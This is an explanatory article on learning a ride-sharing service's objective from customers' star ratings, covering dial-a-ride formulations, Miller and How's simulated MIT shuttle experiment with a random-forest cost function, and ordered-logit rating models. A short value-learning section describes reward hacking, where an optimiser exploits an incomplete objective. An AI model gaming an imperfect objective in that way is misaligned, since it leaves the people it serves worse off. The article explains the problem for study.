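# Learning a Hidden Service Objective from 5-Star Ratings

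## Specifying a service objective or learning it

A service that carries several people in one vehicle has to balance short waits for new passengers against short rides for those already on board, because detours to pick people up make the ride longer. The operator can settle this trade-off in advance by writing a formula into the dispatch software. Alternatively, a program can estimate it from the one-to-five-star ratings that customers give afterwards, which many ride apps already collect. The second approach is a case of preference learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their judgements and choices.

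Take one shuttle and two waiting passengers. He is standing at the stop where the shuttle is now, 8 minutes' drive from his destination. She is at another stop, 5 minutes away. The shuttle can pick him up and collect her on the way, which shortens her wait and lengthens his ride, or it can deliver him first and come back for her. With plausible driving times the two plans look like this, in minutes:

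| | Collect her now | Collect her later |
|---|---|---|
| His wait | 0 | 0 |
| Her wait | 5 | 15 |
| His ride | 12 | 8 |
| Her ride | 11 | 6 |
| Total waiting | 5 | 15 |
| Total riding | 23 | 14 |

(Her own ride is longer if the shuttle collects her now, because she sits through his drop-off.)

Waiting time and ride time are *service metrics*, measurable facts about one customer's service. To choose between the plans, the operator also needs *preference weights*, numbers for how much each metric counts in a customer's satisfaction. If waiting has a weight of 0.7 and riding 0.3, collecting her now gives a weighted time of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 23 = 10.4 minutes and collecting her later gives 14.7, so the shuttle should collect her now. If the weights are swapped, the totals become 17.6 and 14.3, and she should wait. The two plans tie when the weight on waiting is 9/19, about 0.47. Near that point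 a mistaken weight does little harm because the totals are almost equal. But an operator who assumes 0.7 when the true weight is 0.3 chooses a plan that is 3.3 weighted minutes worse, and will repeat the mistake on every similar decision.

### Objectives written by hand

The general form of the puzzle is the *dial-a-ride problem*, in which a planner routes a fleet of shared vehicles to the pickups and drop-offs that customers have requested. *Typology and Literature Review for Dial-a-Ride Problems* (Molenbruch, Braekers and Caris, 2017) describes the standard version, where the planner looks for the cheapest routes that serve every request, subject to vehicle capacity, a maximum route duration, a time window at each stop and a maximum ride time for each passenger. The ride-time limit is specific to transporting people, and the closest problem in goods delivery does not include one by default.

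In that version the customer's comfort appears only as a set of limits. The other traditional device is to put comfort into the objective. *Adaptive Operator Selection in Bilevel Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) has a typical example, which minimises

w₁ × (total vehicle travel time) + w₂ × (total excess ride time),

where excess ride time is the time a passenger spends on board beyond what a direct trip would take. This is a weighted sum, the same device as in the shuttle example, with the operator's driving costs in place of waiting.

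Limits behave differently from weighted sums. If the shuttle operator forbids rides longer than 10 minutes, the shuttle must collect her later, because collecting her now keeps him on board for 12. A 10-minute limit on waiting instead requires collecting her now. With both limits, neither plan is allowed and the operator has to turn her away, even if she would happily have waited the 15 minutes. Differences below a limit don't count, so a wait of 9 minutes is as acceptable as a wait of 1 unless the objective also includes waiting.

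A planner can postpone the choice of weights. *Combining Multicriteria Analysis and Tabu Search for Dial-a-Ride Problems* (Paquette, Cordeau and colleagues, 2012) computes a set of plans, none of which beats another on every criterion, and shows managers what each gain in service would cost. This helps managers understand the trade-off, but somebody still has to pick a plan, and Paquette and colleagues expect managers to use the results to set weights for the daily routing.

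### Wrong weights and wrong structure

*Predictive Positioning and Quality Of Service Ridesharing* (Miller and How, 2016) points out two ways a hand-written objective can fail. The weights or the thresholds in its constraints may be wrong, or its structure may be wrong, so that no choice of numbers would make it match what customers care about.

Wrong numbers are the easier failure to imagine and to fix, and the obvious fix is to ask people. Paquette and colleagues built three measures of inconvenience, weighted 50%, 25% and 25%, from a survey of a dial-a-ride service near Montreal. Researchers contacted 857 users for the survey and received 331 completed questionnaires. This approach is much better than guessing, but it is slow and specific to one group of riders. A planner also cannot work out from the weights alone how many minutes of waiting a given detour is worth, because two of the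 measures are squared times and the third is a squared ratio.

The structure of the objective is harder to get right than its weights. For example, one plan might make two passengers wait 5 minutes each, while another makes one wait 10 minutes and the other not at all. A linear formula scores these plans equally, whatever weight it gives to waiting time, because the total wait is 10 minutes in both. If annoyance grows with the square of the wait, the scores are 50 and 100, and the even split is better. Paquette and colleagues found curves of this kind in their survey and modelled all three of their measures as quadratic. No choice of weights in a linear formula can capture such a curve.

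Planners also disagree about what to measure. *Ride-time inequalities for the event-based formulation of the dial-a-ride problem* (2026) includes a customer-oriented objective that divides each passenger's delay by the length of the direct ride. Ten minutes of delay then count as 2 on a 5-minute trip and as 0.25 on a 40-minute trip. An objective that counts excess minutes treats the two delays as equal. Either objective might be right for some population of riders, and the routing problem does not determine which.

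Machine learning can improve a fleet's decisions without learning the service objective. In *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning for Dynamic Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem*, Su and Ricard (2026) train a model to decide which ride requests to serve now and which to postpone. The model lowers the objective value by 8.7% to 14.3% compared with benchmark policies. Training does not change the objective itself, which is a formula in vehicle travel time and excess ride time, with a maximum ride time for each request.

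### Learning the objective from feedback

The alternative is to treat the objective itself as the unknown. Write **m** for the list of service metrics that describe one customer's ride: the wait, the time on board, the number of stops and so on. Each customer has some satisfaction u(**m**) with a ride like that. The function u is hidden. What the operator sees is a rating y, a whole number from 1 to 5, which reports u(**m**) coarsely and with noise. (A customer moves from one star to the next when satisfaction crosses a *rating threshold*, and the thresholds are hidden too.)

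A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For a shuttle, the situation consists of the vehicles' positions, their current schedules and the open requests, and the action is to assign customers to vehicles and order the stops. In this setting the policy is also called a *dispatch rule*. The *service objective* is how good the service is for its customers, all factors considered, and one simple way to write it is as average satisfaction under a policy π:

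J(π) = average of u(**m**) over the rides that π produces.

The learning problem then runs as follows.

1. Operate the service under some existing policy, the *base policy*, and record a pair (**m**, y) for every customer who leaves a rating.
2. Fit a *rating model* that predicts stars from metrics, and use it to form an estimate û of the hidden function u. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, the same thing is called a reward model.
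3. Choose the policy that maximises the average of û(**m**).

Miller and How do this in the most direct way, by replacing û with the predicted number of stars in a simulation of the MIT campus shuttle. They don't have to choose weights, and because their rating model is a large collection of decision trees, they don't have to assume that satisfaction is linear in any variable.

The procedure has two limitations that more computing cannot remove. First, the true objective J depends on u, but the program maximises û, and the ratings constrain û only for the kinds of ride that the base policy produced. If nobody waited more than 10 minutes, the model's prediction for a 20-minute wait is extrapolation. Second, somebody chose which metrics to include in the list **m**. A flexible model removes the need to guess the shape of the formula, but it cannot use a metric that nobody recorded, so part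 of the structural problem remains.

In *Human Satisfaction as the Ultimate Goal in Ridesharing*, Levinger, Azaria and Hazon (2018) examined how much having the right objective matters compared with optimising a given objective well. They asked people to score imagined private and shared rides on a seven-point scale, discarded those who failed sanity checks or withheld personal details, and trained a neural network on the answers of the remaining 257. Then they assigned simulated airport passengers to vehicles. A fast approximate method that optimised the learned satisfaction function outperformed exact optimisation of simpler objectives. One of these was a weighted sum of time and fare that valued a minute at about $0.30, a figure they took from the average US wage. Another was travel time alone, for which the exact optimum gave every passenger a private vehicle.

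The comparison is somewhat biased because the learned network was also used to score all the methods. The network was not very accurate, either. Its root-mean-square error on new answers was 1.75 points out of seven, and on validation data a plain linear model did almost as well as the best network (1.73 against 1.70). So the experiment supports the claim that *if* the learned function is close to what people want, optimizing it approximately is better than optimizing a cruder formula exactly. It does not establish that the function is close, and the answers are so noisy that it is hard to tell even a curved relationship from a straight one.

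### Value learning

In AI safety research, *value learning* is the proposal that a machine should infer what people want instead of working towards a fixed goal. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defined value learners as agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, given some idea of what counts as evidence about it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compared the task to recognising cats in video, where writing the rule by hand is hopeless, so one trains a recogniser on labelled examples. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argued that even a goal a designer has written out in full is only an observation about what the designer wants, and that a machine should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

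Dewey and Soares were worried about machines far more capable than people, but their reasoning also applies to a shuttle. In Dewey's terms, the stars are the evidence and u is the quantity to maximise. The reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design* are weighted sums of features, like a dispatcher's cost formula. An operator who tuned the weights on quiet mornings has given decent evidence of what they want on quiet mornings, but rather little about what they want during the rush before an exam.

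Soares also explains why a missing metric is worse than it sounds, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system whose objective covers only some of the relevant variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose passengers dislike frequent stops, but the objective contains only waiting and ride time. The objective then doesn't penalise stops themselves, so an optimiser will add any number of them to cut a minute from somebody's wait. Soares warns that learning from labels doesn't solve this by itself, since a training set that covers every dimension its makers thought of may still leave out one that matters. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising an imperfect objective leaves customers worse off than the base policy did.

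### Stars compared with other kinds of feedback

A program could learn u from ratings or from other kinds of evidence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six kinds. Besides ratings, the two with the longest history are comparisons, where a person picks the better of two outcomes, and demonstrations, where a person shows the right behaviour.

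Neither demonstrations nor comparisons suit a shuttle well. To give a demonstration, a passenger would have to dispatch the fleet, and knowing that they hate waiting does not prepare them to do that. A comparison requires someone to judge two rides, but a passenger has taken only one of them. The operator can ask about hypothetical rides, as Levinger and colleagues did, or wait until the same person rides again. A star rating requires only one customer and one ride. Ratings are also easy to collect, because the apps of Uber, Lyft and the MIT shuttle could already ask for them when Miller and How wrote.

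Stars are absolute as well. The usual model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers ride 1 to ride 2 as

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the values of the two rides. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters. Add the same amount to the value of every ride and all the probabilities stay as they were, so comparisons among rides could show that passengers prefer pooled rides to solo ones without revealing that they find both dreadful. A rating of two stars does reveal something of the kind. The price is that the operator has to assume one customer's two stars mean about the same as another's, whereas a comparison stays inside one person's head.

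The main weakness of star ratings is that they are coarse. A choice among five levels can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, while a comparison can carry at most 1 bit. Ratings reach their maximum only if customers use all five levels equally often. If nine in ten customers give five stars, the maximum drops to about 0.7 bits, which is less than a well-chosen comparison yields. The operator also cannot tell from a single rating of the whole ride whether the customer took off a star for the wait or for the detour.

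The experimental evidence gives no reason to reject ratings. Metz and colleagues trained reward models on simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly robot locomotion and driving, and found that other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons. However, their simulated raters were unusually good. They chose from ten levels that divided the true score into equal parts, and real passengers don't have access to that score. When Metz and colleagues added noise to the judgements, models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons both lost more of their agreement with the true reward than models trained on general descriptions of which situations are good or bad.

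## The campus shuttle experiment

In September 2016, three electric carts began carrying volunteers around the MIT campus. According to MIT News' *On-demand mobility experiment coming to MIT*, riders would use a smartphone app to call a cart with a driver. The Aerospace Controls Lab ran the service with Ford, and the app could ask riders for a star rating. In *Predictive Positioning and Quality Of Service Ridesharing for Campus Mobility On Demand*, Miller and How (2016) simulated this service to test whether a dispatcher can learn what customers want from star ratings alone. They published the study at ICRA, a robotics conference, in May 2017.

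The experiment was a simulation. A formula generated the customers' star ratings, and the learning program had no access to it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how real people rate rides. But because Miller and How wrote the formula, they knew what each simulated population wanted. This let them compare the learned dispatch rule with rules aimed at the right goal and at the wrong one, which nobody can do with real customers.

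### The simulated campus

The experiment models the campus as a network of 27 nodes, where customers get on and off, joined by 106 one-way links. Miller and How derived the network from pedestrian tracks recorded by the carts' sensors. Three vehicles, each with three passenger seats, drive at 11 metres per second on streets and 4 metres per second on campus paths.

(The number of nodes may be a slip. The paper also counts 1,056 routes, one for each ordered pair of nodes, but 27 nodes have only 702 such pairs. With 33 nodes there are exactly 1,056, and 33 is the number that Miller and How (2017), in *Demand Estimation and Chance-Constrained Fleet Management for Ride Hailing*, give for a campus network with the same links and routes. Nothing in the results depends on it.)

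Each run covers two hours. Customers appear at 10 randomly chosen nodes, at random times but at a fixed average rate. In the preference experiment that rate is 0.35 customers per minute per vehicle, or about 126 customers per run. Below this rate, a vehicle has usually delivered one passenger before the next appears, so its three seats hardly matter. Above it, passengers start to share vehicles, and reducing waiting time can conflict with reducing riding time. Miller and How chose 0.35 to put the fleet in the ride-sharing range, but it is at the bottom of that range. On a busier campus, the choice of dispatch rule might matter more and the learner's task might be harder.

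A separate procedure decides where idle vehicles wait. It imagines as many future customers as there are idle vehicles and works out the probability of every combination of pickup points. With three idle vehicles, for example, the chance that the next three customers appear at three different nodes with arrival rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ is

3! × (λ₁/Λ) × (λ₂/Λ) × (λ₃/Λ),

where Λ is the arrival rate of the whole network. The program then picks the placement with the lowest expected total wait. There are 3,654 ways to place three vehicles on 27 nodes, few enough to try them all.

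Positioning idle vehicles and sharing rides cut service time (waiting plus riding) by up to 29% compared with doing neither. This is the largest number in the abstract. Positioning alone saved up to 20% when there were few customers. Both figures come from a dispatch rule that minimised service time directly, so neither depends on learning from ratings. The positioning procedure also minimises waiting whatever customers prefer, so the learned preferences affect how the fleet assigns customers but not where it parks.

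### Assigning a request to a vehicle

The dispatch rule runs once for each new request.

1. Take each vehicle in turn and list every way to insert the new pickup and drop-off into its schedule. The pickup must come before the drop-off, and the vehicle must never carry more than three people. If the existing stops keep their order, a vehicle with n stops ahead of it has at most (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 options, which is 3 for one stop and 15 for four.
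2. For each option, compute the service metrics **m** of everybody on that vehicle's schedule, including the new customer. Convert each person's metrics into a cost g(**m**), add up the costs and keep the cheapest schedule.
3. Compute the cost of refusing the new customer, who then walks. Miller and How treat this as a bid from an imaginary "rejection vehicle".
4. Compare the complete outcomes. In each one, either a single vehicle adopts its new schedule and the others keep their old ones, or all of them keep their old schedules and the customer walks. Choose the outcome with the lowest total cost over all customers.

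Suppose the system maximizes the total predicted stars. Vehicle A has two passengers, each with a predicted rating of 5. Picking up a third person would reduce one of those ratings to 4, and the new customer would also give 4. A's total would rise from 10 stars to 13, a gain of 3. Vehicle B is empty but far away, and the new customer would give it only 1. A refused customer would give 2. The request therefore goes to A. If the detour had lowered both passengers' ratings by two stars each, A's gain would have been zero, and the system would have refused the new customer.

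The rejection vehicle replaces the hard limits that dial-a-ride planners often use. Miller and How score a refusal on the same scale as every other outcome and choose it only if it makes customers better off in total. This matters for a learned objective because a hand-written limit on waiting would bring back the assumption about preferences that learning was supposed to remove.

The rule is still a shortcut because it handles one request at a time, doesn't reassign earlier customers to other vehicles, and doesn't account for customers who will probably turn up in the next few minutes. So even a perfect cost function would not guarantee the best possible ratings.

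### The random forest as a cost function

For the learned version of the rule, the cost is

g(**m**) = −RF(**m**),

where RF is a *random forest*, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. For a shuttle, the first might be whether the wait was longer than 6 minutes. For customers with shorter waits, the next might be whether the vehicle made more than two stops, and the tree might predict five stars for everyone whose answer is no both times. To build a tree, a program looks for the metric and cut-off that best separate high ratings from low ones, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each part.

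A single large tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data. A forest reduces this problem by building each tree from a different random sample of the customers and usually by allowing only a few randomly chosen metrics at each question. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when their votes are combined.

Miller and How used classification trees, which treat the five star levels as separate labels. A standard forest of such trees outputs the most common label, which can mislead a dispatcher. If 40 trees out of 100 predict five stars, 35 predict one and 25 predict two, the forest predicts five, although the average prediction is 2.85. That ride would rank above one for which all 100 trees predict four stars. Averaging the trees' predictions would avoid this problem and would also distinguish a four that the trees agree on from one that they are split on.

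The full list **m** has eleven entries. They are the wait, the ride time, the service time, the ride time in excess of a direct trip, the ratio of ride time to direct time, the number of stops while on board, the distance travelled, the time until the system answers the request, the time the trip would take on foot, the service time in excess of walking, and a marker for refused customers. (In the preference experiment Miller and How withheld distance from the forest, to see whether correlated metrics could replace it.)

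Three of the eleven metrics can be calculated from the others. Service time, for instance, is wait time plus ride time. These three are still useful because each question in a tree concerns only one metric. A tree can separate customers who spent more than 12 minutes in total with one question about service time, but it would need several questions about wait and ride times to approximate the same boundary.

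### The simulated customer

Every customer who gets a ride forms five sub-ratings, each from 1 to 5, and the overall rating is their weighted sum:

r = w₁r_wait + w₂r_ride + w₃r_service + w₄r_stops + w₅r_distance.

For the three time factors, the formula measures delay against the time that riding could have saved. If the trip takes 10 minutes on foot and 3 minutes by direct drive, the possible saving is 7 minutes. A customer who waits 7 minutes has lost all of it and gives the lowest sub-rating for waiting. The ride sub-rating does the same with ride time beyond the direct trip, and the service sub-rating uses both delays together. For distance, the lowest sub-rating applies once the trip is 50% longer than the direct route. For stops, the sub-rating is 6 minus the number of stops, but never below 1. (The customer's own drop-off has to count as a stop, or a direct ride would score 6.)

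Miller and How divide each range from best to worst into five steps with exponential spacing, so that ratings fall faster as service gets worse. They don't give the exact spacing, but making each step half as wide as the one before would fit the description. The sub-rating for waiting would then fall from 5 to 4 when the customer has lost 52% of the possible saving, and to 3, 2 and 1 at 77%, 90% and 97%. The high averages in the results also fit steps that narrow. If the steps widened, losing even a tenth of the possible saving would lower the sub-rating by two stars, and three vehicles could hardly average 4.69 from customers who care mostly about waiting.

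For example, a customer has a 900-metre trip that would take 10 minutes on foot or 3 by direct drive. She waits 4 minutes for the shuttle and rides for 5. The shuttle makes one stop for somebody else and travels 1,200 metres with her on board.

| Factor | Calculation | Result | Sub-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 / (10 − 3) | 0.57 | 4 |
| Ride | (5 − 3) / (10 − 3) | 0.29 | 5 |
| Service | (9 − 3) / (10 − 3) | 0.86 | 3 |
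| Stops | 6 − 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance | (1,200 − 900) / 900 | 0.33 | 4 |

Her stars now depend on her weights. Suppose she puts 90% on ride time and 2.5% on each of the other factors. Her rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.025 × (4 + 3 + 4 + 4) = 4.875, which rounds to five stars. If the 90% is on service time instead, she gives 3.125, or three stars, for the same ride. (The paper doesn't mention rounding, but the forest needs whole stars as labels.)

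The simulation draws each customer's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. Its parameters fix the average share of each factor and how far individuals stray from it. Miller and How set the averages but don't report the spread, so it is unclear whether their customers nearly all agreed or differed a lot. If the average weight on one factor is 90%, for example, the standard deviation of that weight could be 3 percentage points or 20.

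A refused customer gives two stars if the refusal arrives within a tenth of the time it would take to walk, and one star otherwise. Since the dispatch rule runs as soon as a request comes in, most refused customers probably gave two stars.

The formula for waiting divides by the possible saving, which isn't one of the eleven metrics, so the forest had to approximate that saving from the walking time and various ride times. Stops were much easier to learn, because the number of stops is one of the metrics.

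### Ratings under six kinds of preference

Miller and How created six populations of customers, which they call preference modes. In five of them, 90% of the average weight is on a single factor, and in the sixth, service time and distance share it. They then compared five dispatch strategies. One minimises the distance the vehicles drive, as an operator might to save fuel. Three concentrate on ride time, service time or waiting time, whatever the customers want. The last uses the random forest, trained separately for each population. These are the average ratings over 20 runs:

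| Strategy | Ride | Wait | Service | Distance | Stops | Combined | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least vehicle distance | 4.70 | 4.53 | 4.22 | 4.10 | 3.91 | 4.17 | 4.27 |
| Ride time | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.97 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.66 |
| Service time | 4.88 | 4.67 | 4.64 | 4.62 | 4.30 | 4.63 | 4.62 |
| Waiting time | 4.42 | 4.69 | 4.09 | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Learned from ratings | 4.96 | 4.67 | 4.63 | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.80 |

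The best evidence for learning is in the first three columns. In each, one fixed strategy has exactly the right focus, and the learned rule comes within 0.5% of it: 4.67 against 4.69 for waiting, 4.96 against 4.97 for riding and 4.63 against 4.64 for service time. These fixed strategies were strong baselines because each used the true rating formula, with the correct steps and comparison with walking, and supplied only its own weights. The forest had to learn both the formula and the weights from examples.

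Minimising waiting time is a risky guess at what customers want. Customers who care about waiting rate this strategy 4.69, only 0.02 higher than the service-time strategy, while customers who care about distance rate it 3.51 because it keeps sending vehicles on detours to pick people up. An operator who had to guess would do much better to minimise ride time or service time, so the learned rule should be judged against those two strategies.

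The learned rule's overall average is 4.80, against 4.66 for the ride-time strategy. More than half of this lead comes from the stops column, where the learned rule scores 4.95 and the best fixed strategy 4.50. Without that column, the averages are 4.76 for the learned rule and 4.70 for ride time. None of the fixed strategies was designed to reduce stops. A strategy that used the true formula with all its weight on stops would probably have come close to the learned rule's score in that column, as its counterparts did in the first three.

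The stops result still has some value. An operator may well fail to think of stops, and the forest identified them as important without anyone singling them out, although someone had to include the number of stops in the list of metrics. The column shows that learning can beat a fixed objective that leaves out the important factor, but it provides little evidence about whether learning beats a sensible objective that includes it.

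Miller and How also didn't test the most obvious hedge, which is to put 20% on each of the five sub-ratings. An operator who knows the formula but not the weights could do this, and it would give every population some protection. It might have scored below 4.80, but it would have been a fairer baseline than a rule based only on waiting.

In the combined column, the learned rule scores 4.60, below the ride-time strategy at 4.70 and the service-time strategy at 4.63. The table has no standard errors. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars and all 2,520 customers in the 20 runs are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. The 0.03 gap with the service-time strategy could then easily be chance, but the 0.10 gap with the ride-time strategy probably isn't. Customers in the same run share the same traffic, so the true uncertainty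 is somewhat larger.

Miller and How attribute the ride-time strategy's success here to the correlation between ride time and ride distance. They don't explain why the forest didn't learn an equally good rule. Withholding distance can't be the whole reason, since the forest reached 4.96 when customers cared almost only about distance.

Rounding may have contributed to the combined mode's poor result. When one factor has 90% of the weight, losing one point on its sub-rating lowers the overall rating by 0.9, which is visible in whole stars. When two factors have 45% each, a customer who gives 4 for service time and 5 for everything else has an overall rating of 4.55, which still rounds to five stars. If the forest learned from rounded stars and the table averages the unrounded formula, some losses that lower the table's averages were missing from the forest's training data. The combined mode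 is also the only one in which customers care substantially about two different things, which is when a dispatcher most needs to learn a trade-off. A single result is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the 4.80 as typical.

### What the training data leave open

Miller and How don't report how many ratings the forest learned from. Training used 10 runs for each preference mode, and at 126 customers per run that would be roughly 1,260 ratings. That is modest for a city service but fairly large for MIT's carts, which MIT (2016) expected 50 to 100 people to test. Even 100 users would each have had to rate about 13 rides. Miller and How give no results for smaller training sets, so it is unclear whether 200 ratings would have been nearly as good.

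The paper also doesn't name the base policy that produced the training ratings. If that policy minimised ride time, customers took few detours, and the forest had to extrapolate whenever the new dispatch rule considered one. The near-perfect scores in the first three columns suggest that the training rides were varied enough for those populations. Anyone repeating the experiment or applying the method to a real fleet would still need to know which policy to start from.

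The average of 4.80 is taken over six forests, each trained separately on ratings from the population it then served, while each fixed strategy served all six populations unchanged. This comparison fairly measures the value of feedback, but it doesn't test a single forest on a population whose preferences are mixed or have changed since training.

Miller and How also assumed that every simulated customer left a rating, including those the system refused to carry, and that only the customer's ride metrics affected the rating. They state the second assumption openly and defend it by saying that a driverless shuttle has no driver to rate. But the MIT carts had drivers, as did the Uber and Lyft rides whose ratings the paper mentions as a possible data source.

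### Tests with real riders

Miller and How planned to test their methods on the physical shuttles next and to fit new rating models to ratings from actual customers. For the 2017 doctoral thesis *Demand estimation and fleet management for autonomous mobility on demand systems*, Miller used the real carts to measure pedestrian traffic but again evaluated the ratings-based dispatcher in simulation. The 2017 paper on ride hailing also used simulation. It mentions that many customers of the real service found the app such a hassle that they walked instead. People who didn't request rides couldn't rate them, so real ratings would have come from the customers who minded the app least.

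Later work has covered parts of the missing test. Levinger and colleagues replaced the invented formula with real people's opinions, but those people were judging rides they had only read about. The authors hoped to get more exact answers from a game that simulates a ride.

In *Factors influencing rideshare satisfaction in a university community*, Almaskati, Kermanshachi and colleagues (2025) fitted several kinds of model to ratings of real journeys to and from a university in Arlington, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. A random forest performed best. A conference version of the work, *Assessing Rideshare Satisfaction among a University Community* (Almaskati, Kermanshachi and colleagues, 2025), used a random forest to predict how likely a ride was to get a high rating. In both papers, the distance and duration of the ride, the month and the day of the week influenced the predictions most.

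This is encouraging for Miller and How's approach, since it suggests that real ratings contain information about the ride. But real ratings also depend on the month and the weekday, which a dispatcher can't change and the simulated customers ignored. Almaskati and colleagues used the forest only for prediction. They didn't test whether using it to assign passengers to vehicles would make riders happier.

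There may be less to gain on a real service than in the simulation. Via, an on-demand shared service in the same city, had an average rating of 4.85 out of 5 in April 2019, according to the City of Arlington's *Data in Action* (2019). This is higher than the learned rule's 4.80 and leaves only 0.15 of a star to gain from better dispatching. Among Miller and How's simulated customers who cared about distance, the choice of strategy changed the average rating by 1.46 stars.

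## What a star rating records

Arlington's customers may have room to become much more satisfied than a gain of 0.15 of a star would suggest. Five stars is the top of the scale, so a satisfied passenger and a delighted one leave the same rating. To infer satisfaction from ratings, an operator needs a model of how customers choose a rating based on how satisfied they are.

### The threshold model

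The standard model adds a random term ε to the customer's hidden satisfaction u(**m**), also called *latent satisfaction*. The random term covers everything else that affects the customer's judgement on the day, such as mood or the weather. Four rating thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄, divide the range of u(**m**) + ε into five intervals. A customer whose total lies between τ₃ and τ₄ gives four stars, and one whose total exceeds τ₄ gives five.

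If ε has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the probability of k stars or fewer is

P(y ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − u(**m**)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The probability of exactly k stars is the difference between neighbouring terms,

P(y = k) = σ(τₖ − u(**m**)) − σ(τₖ₋₁ − u(**m**)),

with τ₀ = −∞ and τ₅ = +∞. Statisticians call this the *ordered logit* model. To fit it, a program looks for the function u and the thresholds that make the recorded ratings most probable. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the same approach to train reward models for language models on graded judgements such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The program learns the thresholds from the data, so nobody has to decide in advance how much better "significantly better" is.

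Suppose the noise has scale 1, as in the formula, and the five-star threshold τ₄ is 0. Raising latent satisfaction from −0.5 to 0.5 then lifts the share of five-star ratings from 38% to 62%, but the same increase from 2 to 3 lifts it only from 88% to 95%. For the difference in five-star shares to be twice its standard error, an operator needs about 31 ratings at each satisfaction level in the first case and about 117 in the second.

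The noise is useful because without it, every customer at 2 or 3 would give five stars, and no number of ratings could distinguish the two levels. With it, some customers have a bad day and drop below the threshold, and fewer do so from 3 than from 2. The operator estimates satisfaction from how often this happens, so the estimate is only as good as the assumed shape of the noise. If the noise were normal instead of logistic, the same four percentages would imply that the improvement at the top was about a fifth smaller than the one in the middle.

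### How much one rating can carry

The most that a rating can carry is its entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of customers who give k stars. H is 2.32 bits if all five levels are equally common, and about 0.65 bits if the shares from five stars down to one are 90, 4, 2, 1 and 3%. A five-star rating then provides only 0.15 bits, since anyone would have guessed it, while a rare two-star rating provides 6.6.

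Even 0.65 bits is an upper limit, because part of the variation is noise. In a fleet where half the rides have a latent satisfaction of 2 and half have 3, learning whether a customer gave five stars provides an average of 0.013 bits about which kind of ride it was. If the two levels are instead −0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.044 bits.

More rating levels would help. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Fast and Slow Learning From Reviews* that a strictly finer rating scale always speeds up learning in a theoretical model of customers who learn a product's quality from reviews. But the benefit depends heavily on which level the operator splits. With the shares above, splitting the five-star customers evenly into "good" and "excellent" would add 0.9 bits to the entropy, while an even split of the one-star customers would add 0.03.

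### The spacing between stars

Averaging star ratings assumes that the step from one star to two equals the step from four to five. Suppose half of service A's customers give one star and half give five, while all of service B's customers give three. Both services average 3.0, but B is better if a three is really worth 3.5, and A is better if it is worth 2.5.

The winner depends on the spacing because neither service is ahead at every level. A has more customers at two stars or below, and B has more at four or below. If one service had a smaller share of customers at or below each level, its average would be higher under any spacing that kept the stars in order.

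The ordered logit model estimates the thresholds, so it doesn't assume equal steps. But it still has to assume a distribution for the latent scale, as the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed for surveys in which people rate their happiness. Purdue University's *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) summarises their argument. People who choose "pretty happy" may differ a lot in how happy they are, and their answers don't show these differences. Other distributions fit the answers equally well and can reverse the ranking of two groups.

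Suppose one dispatch rule produces normally distributed satisfaction with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1, and another produces mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.5. If we replace every satisfaction value x and every threshold with its exponential, each customer stays on the same side of each threshold, so the model predicts the same stars. But the average of eˣ is e^(mean + variance/2), which is 4.5 for the first rule and 6.9 for the second, so the second rule now has the higher average. The stars are therefore not enough to determine whether the second rule's delighted customers make up for its disappointed ones.

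Bond and Lang could reverse standard results in all nine areas of happiness research they examined, including the effects of marriage and having children. They proved that the usual models can rank two groups' average happiness only if the groups' variances are exactly equal, which almost never happens.

Their critics reply that some ways of stretching a scale are much less plausible than others. According to *A Happy Probability* (2024), the useful question is how close people come to equal spacing, since small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured this directly. They asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place sliders on a line to show how far apart they had imagined the numbers. The researchers summarised each answer as

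C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation),

which is 0 for equal gaps and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.17 after corrections for effort and for people who had meant to space the numbers equally. Other methods, such as comparing how tall people say they are on a 0-to-10 scale with their height in centimetres, mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17.

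These small departures can overturn a sizeable lead. If service A gets 55% fives and 45% ones, its average is 3.2, and a C of 0.06 is enough for B's threes to catch up. With a C of 0.17, B can catch up even when about 65% of A's customers give five stars, for an average of 3.6. This happens only if the distortion favours B, and few real services have ratings that differ in shape as much as A's and B's.

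Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing, varying the spacing between answer options. Plausible spacings could reverse the sign of about 25% of the estimates, and about 60% could be reversed by some spacing that kept the options in order. Very precise estimates were much harder to reverse. However, the relative sizes of effects were sensitive to even modest departures from equal spacing, which substantially changed the estimate of how much income would make up for unemployment.

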